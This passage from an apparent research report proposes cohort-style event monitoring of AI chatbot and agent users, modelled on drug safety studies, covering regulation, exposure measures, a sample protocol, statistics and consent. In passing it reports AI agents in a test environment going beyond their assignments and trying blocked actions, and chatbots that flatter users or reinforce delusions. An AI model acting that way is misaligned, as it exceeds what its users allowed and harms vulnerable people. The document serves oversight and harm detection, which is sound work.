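One product at the workshop was an NHS tool that uses a language model to summarise patients' notes. Clinicians review the summaries, but participants worried that clinicians would check less carefully as they came to trust the tool. Shorter review times or less feedback might be signs that this is happening. This kind of harm comes from changes in how people use a product, so tests of the model alone would not reveal it.

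Radiology departments already have a record of every patient whose scan an AI tool has read, which is part of what a cohort study needs. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) advises departments to check the tool's findings regularly, ideally against pathology results or the patient's final outcome. Departments can then calculate the tool's error rate.

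The College gives an example from breast screening. After a hospital updated the software on its mammography system, an AI tool began to flag nearly 50% of scans for recall, three times as many as before. The team could detect the increase because it knew the earlier rate, and recalibration corrected it.

An audit of this kind counts wrong readings rather than everything that happens to the patient. The College recommends regular contact with users, through surveys or other feedback, to catch problems that audits miss, but it does not make this one of its main steps. Its guidance also excludes tools based on language models, the tools ordinary people are most likely to use directly.

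Some hospitals monitor whether an AI system still benefits clinicians and patients, as well as whether it is accurate. Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025) described a framework for this at Stanford Health Care in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*. They warned that the effort and cost could be a problem for health systems with less money.

Even in research on medical AI, few people plan to look for harm. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review, found that only two of 11 studies had planned structured monitoring of adverse events, mostly through patient-reported side effects or standard questionnaires.

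### What the rules require

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. The data can come from the organisations that use a system or from other sources. A provider could survey users, but the article does not require it. The duty was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027 for most of them and August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

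A general-purpose chatbot is not automatically high-risk. The EU has a separate code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can choose to sign. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that both this code and the voluntary guidance on generative AI from NIST, the US standards agency, call for monitoring after release. In practice, this monitoring relies on usage records, feedback channels, and incident reports. Neither the code nor the guidance requires a company to enrol users and ask each one what happened.

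Regulations made in 2024 require manufacturers of medical devices in Great Britain to monitor performance and analyse feedback throughout a device's lifetime, according to the Royal College of Radiologists. Manufacturers do not have to enrol every user in follow-up.

In the United States, no federal law appears to require follow-up of chatbot users. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags* reported in 2025 that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not assess how medical AI performed after authorisation. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose registry had 11 founding health systems, planned to let hospitals share agreed performance measures. This would make hospitals easier to compare, but the data would describe the models rather than what happened to patients.

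*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* notes that some states have passed laws on chatbots in clinical settings. California passed two broader laws in 2025. One requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. From July 2027, the other will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but neither law requires companies to ask users anything.

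Most proposals for new rules would copy voluntary reporting rather than event monitoring. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, at Stanford University, argued for a system to collect reports from AI developers and users about harm. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* calls for a public register where health professionals, users and their families could report harm from chatbots, as they can for medicines.

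*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also recommends adverse event reporting, with some reports mandatory and others voluntary, and describes it as "proactive". In drug safety, such reporting would count as passive surveillance. Mandatory reporting would stop a company from hiding harms it knows about, but a company can't report a harm that no user connects with its product.

A few researchers have suggested going beyond reports. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) lists surveys of affected populations as one way to learn about AI's effects. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (November 2026) describes monitoring users' health outcomes as a long-term goal. Organisations keep their data separately, and they would first have to solve privacy and technical problems and agree on how to share it.

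## What would count as a user, a dose and an event for an AI system?

To follow AI users as the DSRU follows patients, researchers would have to decide whom to include, how to measure use, and what to ask about. No standard settles these questions for AI. The definitions suggested below are inferences from the designs of drug studies, and nobody has tested them on AI users.

Researchers need a list of users for the same reason they need one for drugs. Jiang and Colditz (2026) point out in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* that incident reports without a defined population at risk give neither rates nor valid comparisons. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes sorting types of AI harm by whether they are rare, spreading or established, and also calls for better reporting of exposure.

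### Whom to list

The right person to list depends on how people use the system:

| Setting | Whom to list | Start of follow-up | Who would know what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot | The account holder | First conversation | The user, sometimes a relative |
| Tool for employees | Each employee with access | First use at work | The employee, colleagues, managers |
| Tool used by a doctor | Each patient whose care involved it | First scan or visit with the tool | The patient, later doctors, medical records |
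| Agents run by a firm | The firm, or the team in charge of them | First real task | Engineers, security staff, customers |

Accounts don't match people exactly. A family may share one, and one person may have two, so the first questionnaire should ask who uses the account. In a clinic, the doctor operates the tool but the patient bears the risk. Patients may not know that software analyzed their scan, so the hospital would have to list the patients exposed to it.

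Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. Jiang and Colditz treated agents as a cohort. They enrolled 200 agents, built on nine models, and gave each the same 18 tasks in a test environment. In 18% of the 3,600 attempts, the agent went beyond its assignment, for example by searching outside its folder or trying something the environment blocked. The odds of this were about twice as high if the agent had already opened a file it didn't need (95% interval 1.08 to 3.55). In a second cohort, when two agents built on the same model did the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs.

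The follow-up was complete because the researchers had a record of every action. But they measured what agents did in a test environment, and a firm also needs to know what happened to its data, customers and staff.

### Harm to people who never used the system

Even a complete cohort of users leaves out people harmed by somebody else's use. If a pupil uses an image generator to make a fake nude picture of a classmate, the pupil may have nothing to report, and the classmate, who has never used the program, gets no questionnaire. Medicines raise this problem less often, although thalidomide injured children whose mothers had taken it.

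*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most harmed people or organisations that had not used the system. Malicious use contributed to 198 of the incidents. The true share of incidents that harm non-users may be lower, because incident databases are more likely to include sensational cases such as deepfake impersonations. They also tend to miss harms that build up slowly, which may fall mainly on users.

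If some people's use affects others around them, it makes more sense to list everyone in a school, clinic or workplace. A school could question all its pupils, including those who never use AI, and compare their answers with those from schools that have not introduced the system. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) borrows terms from air pollution research for this distinction, calling direct use "personal exposure" and using "ambient exposure" for what reaches people through institutions and shared information whether or not they use AI.

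A group is also the better unit when people share work. If one engineer's coding assistant introduces a fault and a colleague has to repair it at night, neither may link the repair to the assistant, but the link could show up in the team's records. But people in the same school or firm have much in common, so researchers need many schools or firms, not just many people. They would still miss people outside these groups, such as a stranger whom a scammer phones using a cloned voice. Police records and voluntary reports are better sources for such cases.

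### Measuring the dose

A patient's dose is usually measured in milligrams a day. For an AI user, researchers could record time spent, messages sent, types of task, how much the system is allowed to do without approval, and the model version. Parikh and colleagues also include dependency, meaning how much someone relies on AI. But dependency may result from use, so adjusting for it could remove part of the effect researchers want to measure.

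Time spent and number of messages are crude measures of dose on their own. An hour spent on recipes is a different exposure from an hour spent discussing suicidal thoughts, and an agent with permission to make payments can do a lot of damage in a minute. A simple scale for autonomy might have three levels: the system gives advice, it prepares an action for a person to approve, or it acts without approval.

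The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. Jiang and Colditz counted follow-up in completed tasks because models work at different speeds. Suppose that in one month agent A completes 1,000 tasks and deletes needed data five times, while agent B completes 100 tasks and deletes needed data twice. Agent A has more deletions per month, but agent B has more per task (2% versus 0.5%). A firm with a fixed amount of work to delegate should care more about the rate per task.

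People who stop using the system should stay in the cohort. In the year-long Character.AI study, 108 of the 439 people who answered the follow-up no longer used chatbots. Zhang and colleagues counted their use as zero and kept them in the main analysis. If researchers drop people who stop, they can miss withdrawal effects, as Lareb may have done with duloxetine.

### Models that change during follow-up

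A chatbot may behave differently in June than it did in January, even under the same name, whereas a tablet normally keeps the same ingredients. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play a troubled or conspiracy-minded user in conversations with ChatGPT models. When they tested the same model endpoint (the address through which software reaches a model) two months apart, its behaviour reversed completely.

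Users notice changes too. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (Munira and Manikonda, 2026) matched 210,840 reviews of the Character.AI app to the version available at the time. The average rating moved by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale from one version to the next. People choose whether to write a review, and many complaints were about advertisements or login problems, so the ratings are weak evidence of harm.

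Researchers could handle updates by dividing each person's time between versions. Someone followed from January to June, with an update on 1 March, would contribute two months to the old version and four to the new one. This works only if the provider discloses every important change and its date.

Updates can also help researchers. If a company switches everyone to a new version on the same day, users' preferences don't determine who gets it. A sudden rise in an event after the switch would be fairly good evidence that the update caused it, unless something else changed that week.

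Replacing a model may itself harm people. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that some users had thought of GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist and found its successors cold. After a severe backlash, OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users. Researchers who counted every event after the switch as an effect of GPT-5 could wrongly include effects of losing GPT-4o.

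### Several products, and one model in many products

Many people use more than one chatbot, although estimates vary widely. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) found that 82.4% of 170 users surveyed in late 2025 had used at least two in the past six months. The respondents came mainly from online technology communities, so the figure is probably too high for the public. App data reported in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) suggest that only one in five AI users has several apps, but such data could miss people who use one chatbot on a phone and another in a browser.

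A representative American survey from February 2026 suggests that chatbots share many of their users. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported that about half of adults used chatbots. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), the shares of adults using each of seven chatbots add up to 116%, so the average user used a little over two of them.

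The questionnaire should therefore cover every AI product a person uses, as the malaria forms covered other recent medicines. If nearly everyone who tries a new chatbot already uses another, the study measures the effect of adding or switching products, not of starting to use AI. People with no exposure to AI would be hard to find for comparison, because six in ten adults in the American survey read AI summaries in search results and another tenth were not sure whether they did.

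People can also use the same model through many products. Kirgis and colleagues compared ChatGPT with the API, which developers use to build a model into their own software. With GPT-4o, harmful behaviours such as reinforcing delusions were nearly twice as intense through the API, while ChatGPT suggested outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5, the gap was smaller and reversed. These results come from only 14 conversations for each combination, but they are a good reason to record both the model and the product.

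### What a provider's logs can supply

Researchers could use a provider's logs much as they use prescription records in England. The logs could give them a list of accounts, each account's date of first use and amount of use, and, if the company keeps it, the model version that produced each answer. Logs also avoid the errors people make when they estimate their own screen time.

Parikh and colleagues compare research that relies on platform data to studying smoking using only people who buy cigarettes. The criticism is fair if the aim is to learn how users differ from non-users. It applies less to follow-up itself, since PEM also starts with people who received the product. Platform logs still lack a comparison group and any record of what happened after the conversation ended.

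Estimating harm from the text of conversations is risky. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, cite one developer's estimate that 0.01% of messages in a week showed possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. This share of messages doesn't show how many people were affected. If a million users sent 100 messages each, 0.01% would be 10,000 messages, which could come from 10,000 people or from a few hundred.

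Automatic monitoring is incomplete even for technical failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A model's developer may also see only requests from another company's software and not know who is using that software.

### Defining an event

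Researchers could adapt PEM's broad definition of an event to AI users by counting any new problem, new need for professional help, significant loss or gain, unexpected change in health, work, money or relationships, or anything else the person thinks important enough to mention. They would count these events whether or not AI had any part in them.

Existing definitions of an AI incident are closer to a suspected adverse reaction than to an event in event monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues quote the OECD's definition, which counts an event only if an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses, but someone must still have linked them to AI.

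This can force researchers to guess. In one incident that Li and colleagues coded, a chatbot convinced its user to have a dog put down. The reports did not establish whether the decision was wrong, so the researchers assumed the worst case. In an event study, the user would report that the dog had died, and researchers could ask about the circumstances later.

People who know a study is about AI may mainly report events they blame on AI. Asking first what has happened to them, and only then about AI, might reduce this bias.

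### A chatbot user, a software team and a clinic

Chatbot users could report that they had started mental health treatment, lost money or ended a relationship. They would usually know whether these things had happened, but someone in a severe crisis might not reply. Starting treatment can be a good outcome if the chatbot persuaded someone to get help they already needed, so the form should ask how the person was before they started using the chatbot.

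Li and colleagues' list of 41 harms in 12 categories, including psychological and financial harm, could help code the answers. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) offers a finer list of 66 types. Harms to children need extra codes. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, found that categories designed for adults did not fit, so it added types such as compulsive use and over-reliance.

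A software team's on-call engineers would know about an outage, but they might discover deleted data only when somebody needed it, and might first hear of a security breach from a customer. The team's records from before it adopted the AI tool would show how often these events used to happen, a baseline that most chatbot users don't have.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) provides a five-point severity scale based on the damage and the work needed to repair it. The top score covers immediate, irreversible harm, such as the loss of 3,000 lines of working code. Researchers could apply the scale to any outage without first deciding whether AI was responsible. The form should also have space to record effects on the engineers. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* cites a survey of 1,488 American corporate workers in which 14% reported mental fatigue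 from using or overseeing AI.

A missed diagnosis is harder to record because nobody knows about it at first. If an AI tool misses a tumour and the radiologist accepts its result, the hospital records a normal scan. The event appears months later as a new cancer diagnosis, perhaps at another hospital. Researchers would need to follow patients long enough to see that diagnosis, then have a specialist re-examine the earlier scan.

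They could record the diagnosis itself using MedDRA, the standard dictionary of medical terms in drug safety. They would also need the details that Balendran and colleagues wanted in case reports, including the software version, the other equipment involved and the sequence of events. Automatic logs often lack this clinical context. Developers and hospitals would both have to contribute, since *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* expects developers to watch for changes in a system's performance and hospitals to watch the safety of clinical work.

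None of the lists of AI harms is enough by itself, because their compilers worked from cases in which someone already blamed AI. The lists may have no term for an ordinary divorce or a failed exam, so researchers may have to build their own dictionary, as the malaria centres did. They could first give each event a neutral name, such as "relationship ended", and add a harm code only after review. Two people should code each answer independently, because reasonable people can classify the same AI incident differently.

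### Are the harms too varied and diffuse?

A sceptic could object that event recording suits medicines because they act on the body, whereas AI might affect a person's job, savings, beliefs or marriage. A form that covered everything would mostly record the ordinary troubles of life. Some effects also have no clear beginning. Li and colleagues give the loss of critical thinking as an example of a harm that may accumulate without any single incident.

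Finney and Inman developed event monitoring for effects that nobody could list in advance, so the variety of harms is less of an obstacle than it may seem. If people who start using a financial assistant miss more tax deadlines than expected, the excess is a signal, just as extra broken legs would be among people taking a blood-pressure tablet. Some signals would be false alarms, so researchers would have to check each one in new data.

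Diffuse harm is a more serious difficulty, because a gradual loss of skill or confidence may never produce an event that anyone would write down. Researchers would have to measure it with tests or scales, as the chatbot trials did with loneliness. Even repeated measurement would fail if AI changed a whole profession or the news that everyone reads, because the comparison group would change too.

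## How would a cohort study of a newly released AI system be run, and what could it detect?

A company that releases a new chatbot could invite some of its first users into a study, and an independent organisation could ask them over the next six months what had happened to them. The protocol described here combines parts of the drug programmes, but nobody has run it.

### An illustrative protocol for a chatbot

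Suppose researchers want to follow 10,000 adults who start using a new general-purpose chatbot in the two weeks after its release.

| Step | What the study would do | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Finding users | The provider invites a random sample of accounts at first use | PEM's use of prescription records, Lareb's invitations at the pharmacy |
| Holding the list | An independent body keeps the contact details | The DSRU |
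| Baseline | Users describe their health, work, money and relationships, and any events in the past three months | The WHO's malaria forms, SCEM |
| Follow-up | Users answer questionnaires after 1, 3 and 6 months | Lareb's web questionnaires |
| Serious events | Staff interview the user and, with permission, ask for records | PEM |
| Silence | Staff contact a person whom the user nominated | The WHO's home visits, carers' answers in the vaccine studies |

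The independent body should control the sampling, so that the provider can't leave out accounts that worry it. For example, it could draw a digit after the release and have the provider invite every new account whose randomly assigned number ends in that digit. A million new accounts would produce about 100,000 invitations, enough for 10,000 participants if 10% of people agreed. That rate is only slightly higher than the 8% who took part in Kaiser's vaccine surveys.

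Users would register on the independent body's own website, so the provider would not see their answers or learn who had joined. If the provider knew who the participants were, it could give them stronger safeguards than everyone else. The researchers should also wait until the end of the study to ask the provider for participants' usage records, because the request would identify them.

Registration should close two days after first use. The Dutch vaccine cohort had the same limit, according to *Sex-disaggregated outcomes of adverse events after COVID-19 vaccination*. Few people would know within two days whether a chatbot had harmed them, so registering after first use should distort a chatbot study less than a vaccine study.

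In each questionnaire, researchers would first ask users what had happened to them, then ask about AI. They would also ask about the outcome of any event the user had already reported, as the Italian vaccine researchers did.

Interviews would be necessary because short written accounts of serious events are hard to interpret. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports from people who believed a chatbot had harmed their own mental health or that of someone they knew. Pairs of clinically experienced raters agreed on whether delusions were present in only 71% of the reports. The support group that collected the reports had removed all contact details for privacy, so the researchers couldn't ask for more information.

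### When a user stops answering

Many people would drop out soon after joining. *Adherence to digital pregnancy care* describes an app-based study of pregnant women in which 284 of the 528 participants completed the baseline questionnaire, and 69% of those 284 dropped out before the next step. Only 53 people completed every step. Patients in a telemedicine programme did better, completing 46% of the 53,364 questionnaires they received, according to *Implementing Systematic Patient-Reported Measures for Chronic Conditions*. A chatbot study that got answers from half its users would therefore be doing fairly well.

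A nominated contact could report some of the events that users can't report themselves. Morrin and colleagues' figures imply that 60% of the 90 reports from relatives and other people described a loss of insight, meaning that the person no longer recognised that something was wrong. Only 22% of the 95 reports from users did. Relatives may have written mainly about the most severe cases, but users without insight are also less likely to report a problem. Only other people can report a user's suicide, and four reports did so.

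Using contacts would have drawbacks too. A user might nominate a partner and then separate from them, so users should be able to change their contact at any time. Staff would have to ask the contact about events without revealing the user's answers. A contact who knows that the study is about AI might be quick to blame the AI for events, so researchers should count contacts' reports separately and use contacts in the same way in any comparison group. The most isolated users may have nobody to nominate.

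The researchers should account for people who never answer a follow-up questionnaire, whom the Dutch and Italian vaccine researchers left out. They could choose a few hundred of these people at random and try much harder to reach them. Suppose half the cohort answers and 2% of those people report a serious event. If the researchers then find a rate of 4% among the others, the rate for the whole cohort is about 3%. This estimate would still be uncertain, because some of the people chosen would never respond.

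### A shorter version for workplace agents

For agents that carry out tasks at work, the provider would invite a random sample of firms, each at the time it assigned an agent its first real task. Each firm would name one employee to answer on its behalf, much as a specialist answers for patients in SCEM. Someone in operations or security would be a better choice than the manager who bought the agent, who may not want to admit that the purchase was a mistake. The firm should also name a deputy, since the study could lose the firm if the first employee left.

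The named employee would use the firm's records to count outages, data losses, security breaches and customer complaints in the three months before the firm began using the agent. After one and three months of use, the employee would report the same kinds of events in questionnaires, whether or not an agent was involved. The provider would supply the number of tasks completed, and the firm's engineers would use its logs to reconstruct serious events. Other employees should have a confidential way to write to the researchers, because the named employee may not know, for example, that a colleague spent a weekend repairing an agent's work.

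The number of firms would matter more than the number of tasks, because one bad setting can cause hundreds of errors in the same firm. If 400 firms took part and none reported a security breach, the upper limit on the risk would be 3/400 by the rule of three, or 0.75% of firms in three months. That assumes every firm would have discovered and reported any breach. Firms would be more likely to report breaches if the researchers promised not to identify them to customers, insurers or the provider.

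### What 10,000 users could reveal

Suppose the chatbot causes a severe, distinctive harm in one user in 2,000 within six months. In a cohort of 10,000, researchers should expect five cases on average. They might want at least three before treating them as a signal. If the average number of cases is m, the chance of seeing three or more is:

1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2)

For m = 5, this is 87.5%. The chance falls quickly if the researchers don't hear about every case:

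| Share of cases that researchers hear about | Expected number | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 99% | 87.5% |
| Half | 2.5 | 92% | 46% |
| A quarter | 1.25 | 71% | 13% |
| A tenth | 0.5 | 39% | 1% |

If half the users reply, and harmed users reply as often as the rest, the chance that at least three cases are reported is 46%. If harmed users are half as likely to reply as others, the chance falls to 13%. Reports from nominated contacts would therefore be most valuable for severe, rare harms.

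Three cases would not prove that the chatbot caused them. Suppose the same event happens to one person in 2,000 who doesn't use the chatbot. With 10,000 people in each group, researchers should expect ten cases among users and five in the comparison group. If the chatbot had no effect, 15 cases would still split at least that unevenly about 30% of the time. Researchers would have to rely on the details of each case, such as what the chatbot had told the person and when.

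Common problems are easier to count, but the difference between groups must also be large for the study to detect it. Suppose 3.0% of a comparison group of 10,000 people lose their job within six months. If 3.3% of 10,000 chatbot users lose theirs, the difference is 0.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 0.8, and chance could easily explain it. If 4.0% of users lose their job, the difference is 1.0 point, with an interval from 0.5 to 1.5, and chance is an unlikely explanation. Even if only half of each group replied, that interval would run from 0.3 to 1.7, still above zero.

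Researchers would need answers from about 53,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller rise. That is several times the size of a normal PEM cohort, but a large AI provider could invite enough people. Morrin and colleagues cite a figure of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users.

A larger sample would not remove non-response bias. If chatbot users who had lost their job were 10% less likely to reply than everyone else, the apparent rate among users would fall from 3.3% to about 3.0%, and the difference would disappear. Some of the many event rates compared would also differ by chance, so researchers should check any surprising result in the next cohort.

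### Choosing a comparison group

A staggered release would give the best comparison if the provider decided at random who got the new model first. For three months, 10,000 new users could use the new model while another 10,000 used the previous one. Both groups would answer the same questions in the same weeks, so a recession or an exam season would affect both.

This comparison would end when everyone got the new model, so it couldn't reveal harms that take longer to appear. Some people in the delayed group might try the new model through another product, which would make the two groups' results more alike. If both models harmed users equally, the study would find no difference between them.

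A release that starts with certain countries or paying customers would be less useful, because those users differ from the others in many ways. Danish researchers worked with a staged rollout of this kind for COVID-19 vaccines. *Cohort profile* describes how they sent a first questionnaire in May 2021, before the general population under 65 could get vaccinated, and timed the next two to follow each age group's vaccination dates. This gave them a baseline from before vaccination, but people offered the vaccine at different times also differed in age.

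Researchers could instead use people who stay on the old model as a comparison group, if the provider still offers it. Many of these people would have stayed because the old model suits them, so it would look safer than it is, as Indocid did in the DSRU's early study. Others might be unusually attached to the old model, which could make it look worse. Comparing only people who started using each model in the same month would exclude long-term users, but it would not remove the effect of people choosing one model over the other.

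People on a waiting list are more like the new users, since they also want the product. But if the provider admits people in the order they joined, the first users will be the keenest, and they may use the chatbot more heavily. The provider could reduce this problem by drawing names from the list at random. People who are waiting may also turn to a rival chatbot.

The easiest comparison to arrange is with the user's own months before starting the chatbot. But users may forget events from three months ago, which would make the earlier period seem to have had too few events and the chatbot seem too harmful. The reason for starting can also distort the comparison, as in before-and-after drug studies. Someone who turned to the chatbot after a relationship ended might have recovered anyway, which would make the chatbot look beneficial.

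The self-controlled case series also needs enough events. *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series for Drug Safety Signal Detection* tested the method on medical records and treated its statistical power as satisfactory only if at least five events fell within 30 days of a prescription, among other conditions. A harm that affected one chatbot user in 2,000 over six months would average fewer than one case a month in a cohort of 10,000.

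Researchers can use more than one comparison group. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to compare 1,250 patients given the painkiller methoxyflurane with two other groups, a similar number of patients treated over the same period and a larger number from another period. If an AI provider ran a cohort for every major release, researchers could use the previous cohort as a second comparison group, but they would have to allow for changes in who uses chatbots and in what else is available.

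### Consent and private conversations

PEM enrols people without their consent, which would be hard to justify here because the provider can ask every user on screen. Users should be able to agree separately to the questionnaires, the release of their usage records, and contact with a relative, and to refuse any one of these without being excluded from the others.

Most conversations could stay with the provider. If a user reported a serious event, staff could ask to see the relevant messages, and the user could choose what to share. Some people would leave out embarrassing messages that might explain what happened, but a demand for complete records would probably put off many more, especially those who had discussed an illness or a crime. Conversations can also contain private details about friends and relatives who never agreed to take part.

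Some answers would show that a user was in immediate danger, so staff would have to read the answers within hours or days of receiving them. The consent form should explain when staff would call a relative or the emergency services. That warning might make some users less frank, but it would be wrong to collect reports of suicidal thoughts and leave them unread until the analysis.

Employees may not feel free to refuse consent if their manager wants the firm to take part, so managers should not learn which employees have written to the researchers. *Intensive Monitoring Studies for Assessing Medicines* reports a similar problem in Kenya, where some women couldn't agree to join a drug study without their husbands' permission.

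### Children and teenagers

In the vaccine studies, adults often answered for children. Parents or legal representatives could do so in the European study (*Safety of COVID-19 Vaccines among People with History of Allergy*). In Thailand, researchers followed 36,808 volunteers aged 10 to 17 and sent the questionnaires to their guardians by text message (*Safety after BBIBP-CorV (Sinopharm) COVID-19 Vaccine in Adolescents Aged 10–17 Years*).

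Parents can report a child's fever, but they may know nothing about the child's conversations with a chatbot. Of the 13 reports about people under 18 in Morrin and colleagues' study, 12 came from the young people themselves. The reports came from a self-selected group, but they suggest that teenagers should answer the questions themselves, with a parent's permission where the law requires it.

Asking parents for permission would exclude teenagers who hide their use from them, and those teenagers may be at greater risk. Some teenagers would also have given the provider a false age and could end up in the adult cohort. A separate study through schools would probably reach teenagers better than invitations to account holders.

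### Payment and cost

A payment might improve the response rate, although the evidence from doctors is limited. *A small unconditional non-financial incentive suggests an increase in survey response rates* reports a trial with 125 doctors aged 45 or over. Of those who received a small gift, 61.9% returned a questionnaire, compared with 46.8% of the others, but the difference could have been due to chance.

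Users should receive the same payment whether or not they have anything to report. A free subscription would be a poor reward because it could increase their use of the chatbot and so change the exposure under study. Any payment may also attract people who answer "nothing happened" as quickly as possible.

The cost would depend mostly on payments and staff time. Paying a total of 20,000 people across two groups $10 for each of four questionnaires would cost $800,000. If 3% of them reported a serious event at each of three follow-ups, staff would have to conduct 1,800 interviews. At an hour each, including notes, the interviews would take one person about a year. These figures are assumptions, not estimates from a real budget, and they leave out software, security and analysis.

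Automation could save some staff time. During the pandemic, Lareb handled a third of its voluntary reports on COVID-19 vaccines without staff, but van Hunsel and Kant acknowledged that its software was not good enough at coding reactions that people described in their own words. Language models might do this better now, though researchers should check their coding, especially if the model doing the coding is also the one being studied.

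### Keeping the provider at a distance

If the provider pays, it should not choose the researchers or have a veto over the results. A regulator could collect the money from AI companies, commission the study, and set aside enough at the start to complete the follow-up. Having the money in advance would reduce the risk of a sudden loss of funding like the one that ended New Zealand's programme.

The English drug studies, which manufacturers mostly fund, are an imperfect model for an AI cohort study. EMA notes that researchers need approval to publish results from SCEM data, but doesn't specify who gives it. Researchers running an AI cohort study should publish the protocol before the system's release and be free to publish the results whether or not the provider likes them.

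Researchers with no financial links to AI companies may be hard to find. Two members of Morrin's team declared OpenAI funding for other mental health research, though OpenAI played no part in the study. Such disclosure is useful, but the body that holds the contact list and decides which events to investigate should be more independent of AI companies.

### Getting a provider to cooperate

A provider that cooperates voluntarily can also stop. Twitter, now X, ended free data access for academics in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool widely used by social media researchers (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

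The European Union's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request internal data from the largest online services to study risks to society. On 31 August 2026, the EU designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI must meet extra obligations by January 2027, such as assessing risks to users' physical and mental well-being, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

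It is unclear how much of ChatGPT this covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) pointed out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that many conversations don't involve a web search. They thought there was a case for treating the chat function as a related system whose risks OpenAI must assess.

The process has also been slow. It opened in October 2025, and researchers had submitted 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reported that no applicant had received any data by then. By September, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

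Even a successful application would not be enough to set up a cohort. Researchers could request data the company holds, such as usage records, but they would also need the company to invite its users to join, and the right of access does not clearly cover this. The Act's separate right to publicly accessible data is little help because most conversations are private. Regulators would probably need a specific power to require a cohort, like medicines regulators' power to demand a safety study after approval.

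Any such power should come with conditions for the researchers. For access to public data, the European Commission (2025) requires researchers to be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data, and use only the data they need. The same conditions would suit a chatbot cohort.

### Results before the next model

Traditional event monitoring would be too slow for chatbots. The PEM studies in the 2019 review followed each patient for a median of six months but took a median of almost three years to complete. A provider with many new users could fill a cohort in two weeks, and web questionnaires would avoid the delays of paper forms.

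The model might still be replaced before the study ended. In April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. In August, about four months later, it replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model. Suppose a model released in 2026 lasts for four months, or about 17 weeks. If enrolment takes two weeks, and replies and analysis take another two, the results would arrive as follows:

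| Questionnaire | Results available after release | Model still in use? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | About 8 weeks | Yes |
| 3 months | About 17 weeks | Just about to be replaced |
| 6 months | About 30 weeks | No |

Researchers could report some findings sooner. Lareb published weekly updates early in the vaccination campaign, and a chatbot study could publish weekly updates on confirmed serious events and the number of people followed. Within two months, it could also report how often users had common early problems, such as losing sleep or money. Formal comparisons between groups should wait for the scheduled questionnaires, because comparing groups every week would produce more false alarms.

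Rapid results are useful only if the provider can act on them. At the MHRA workshop on medical AI, participants said that companies should decide in advance when to return to an earlier version after a safety problem. They considered changing the underlying model riskier than making a small change to its instructions, but warned that many small changes can add up. A provider could therefore start a new cohort for each new underlying model and record the dates of smaller updates within each cohort.

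Dated follow-up would help settle questions that voluntary reports leave open. In Morrin and colleagues' data, most of the harms with a known date began between April and September 2025, after the flattering update and the introduction of memory across chats. But only 86 of the 185 reports gave a month, and chatbot use was growing. Researchers could have compared rates of harm if they had enrolled cohorts before and after the update.

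Results that arrive after a model has been replaced would still be useful, because its successor may have the same fault. Six months may also be too short, since the median was 12 months among the 64 reports that stated how long the person had used a chatbot. If the independent body kept the contact list, with users' permission, it could ask later about harms that take longer to appear, as the DSRU did for vigabatrin.

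### Dangers that a cohort can't address

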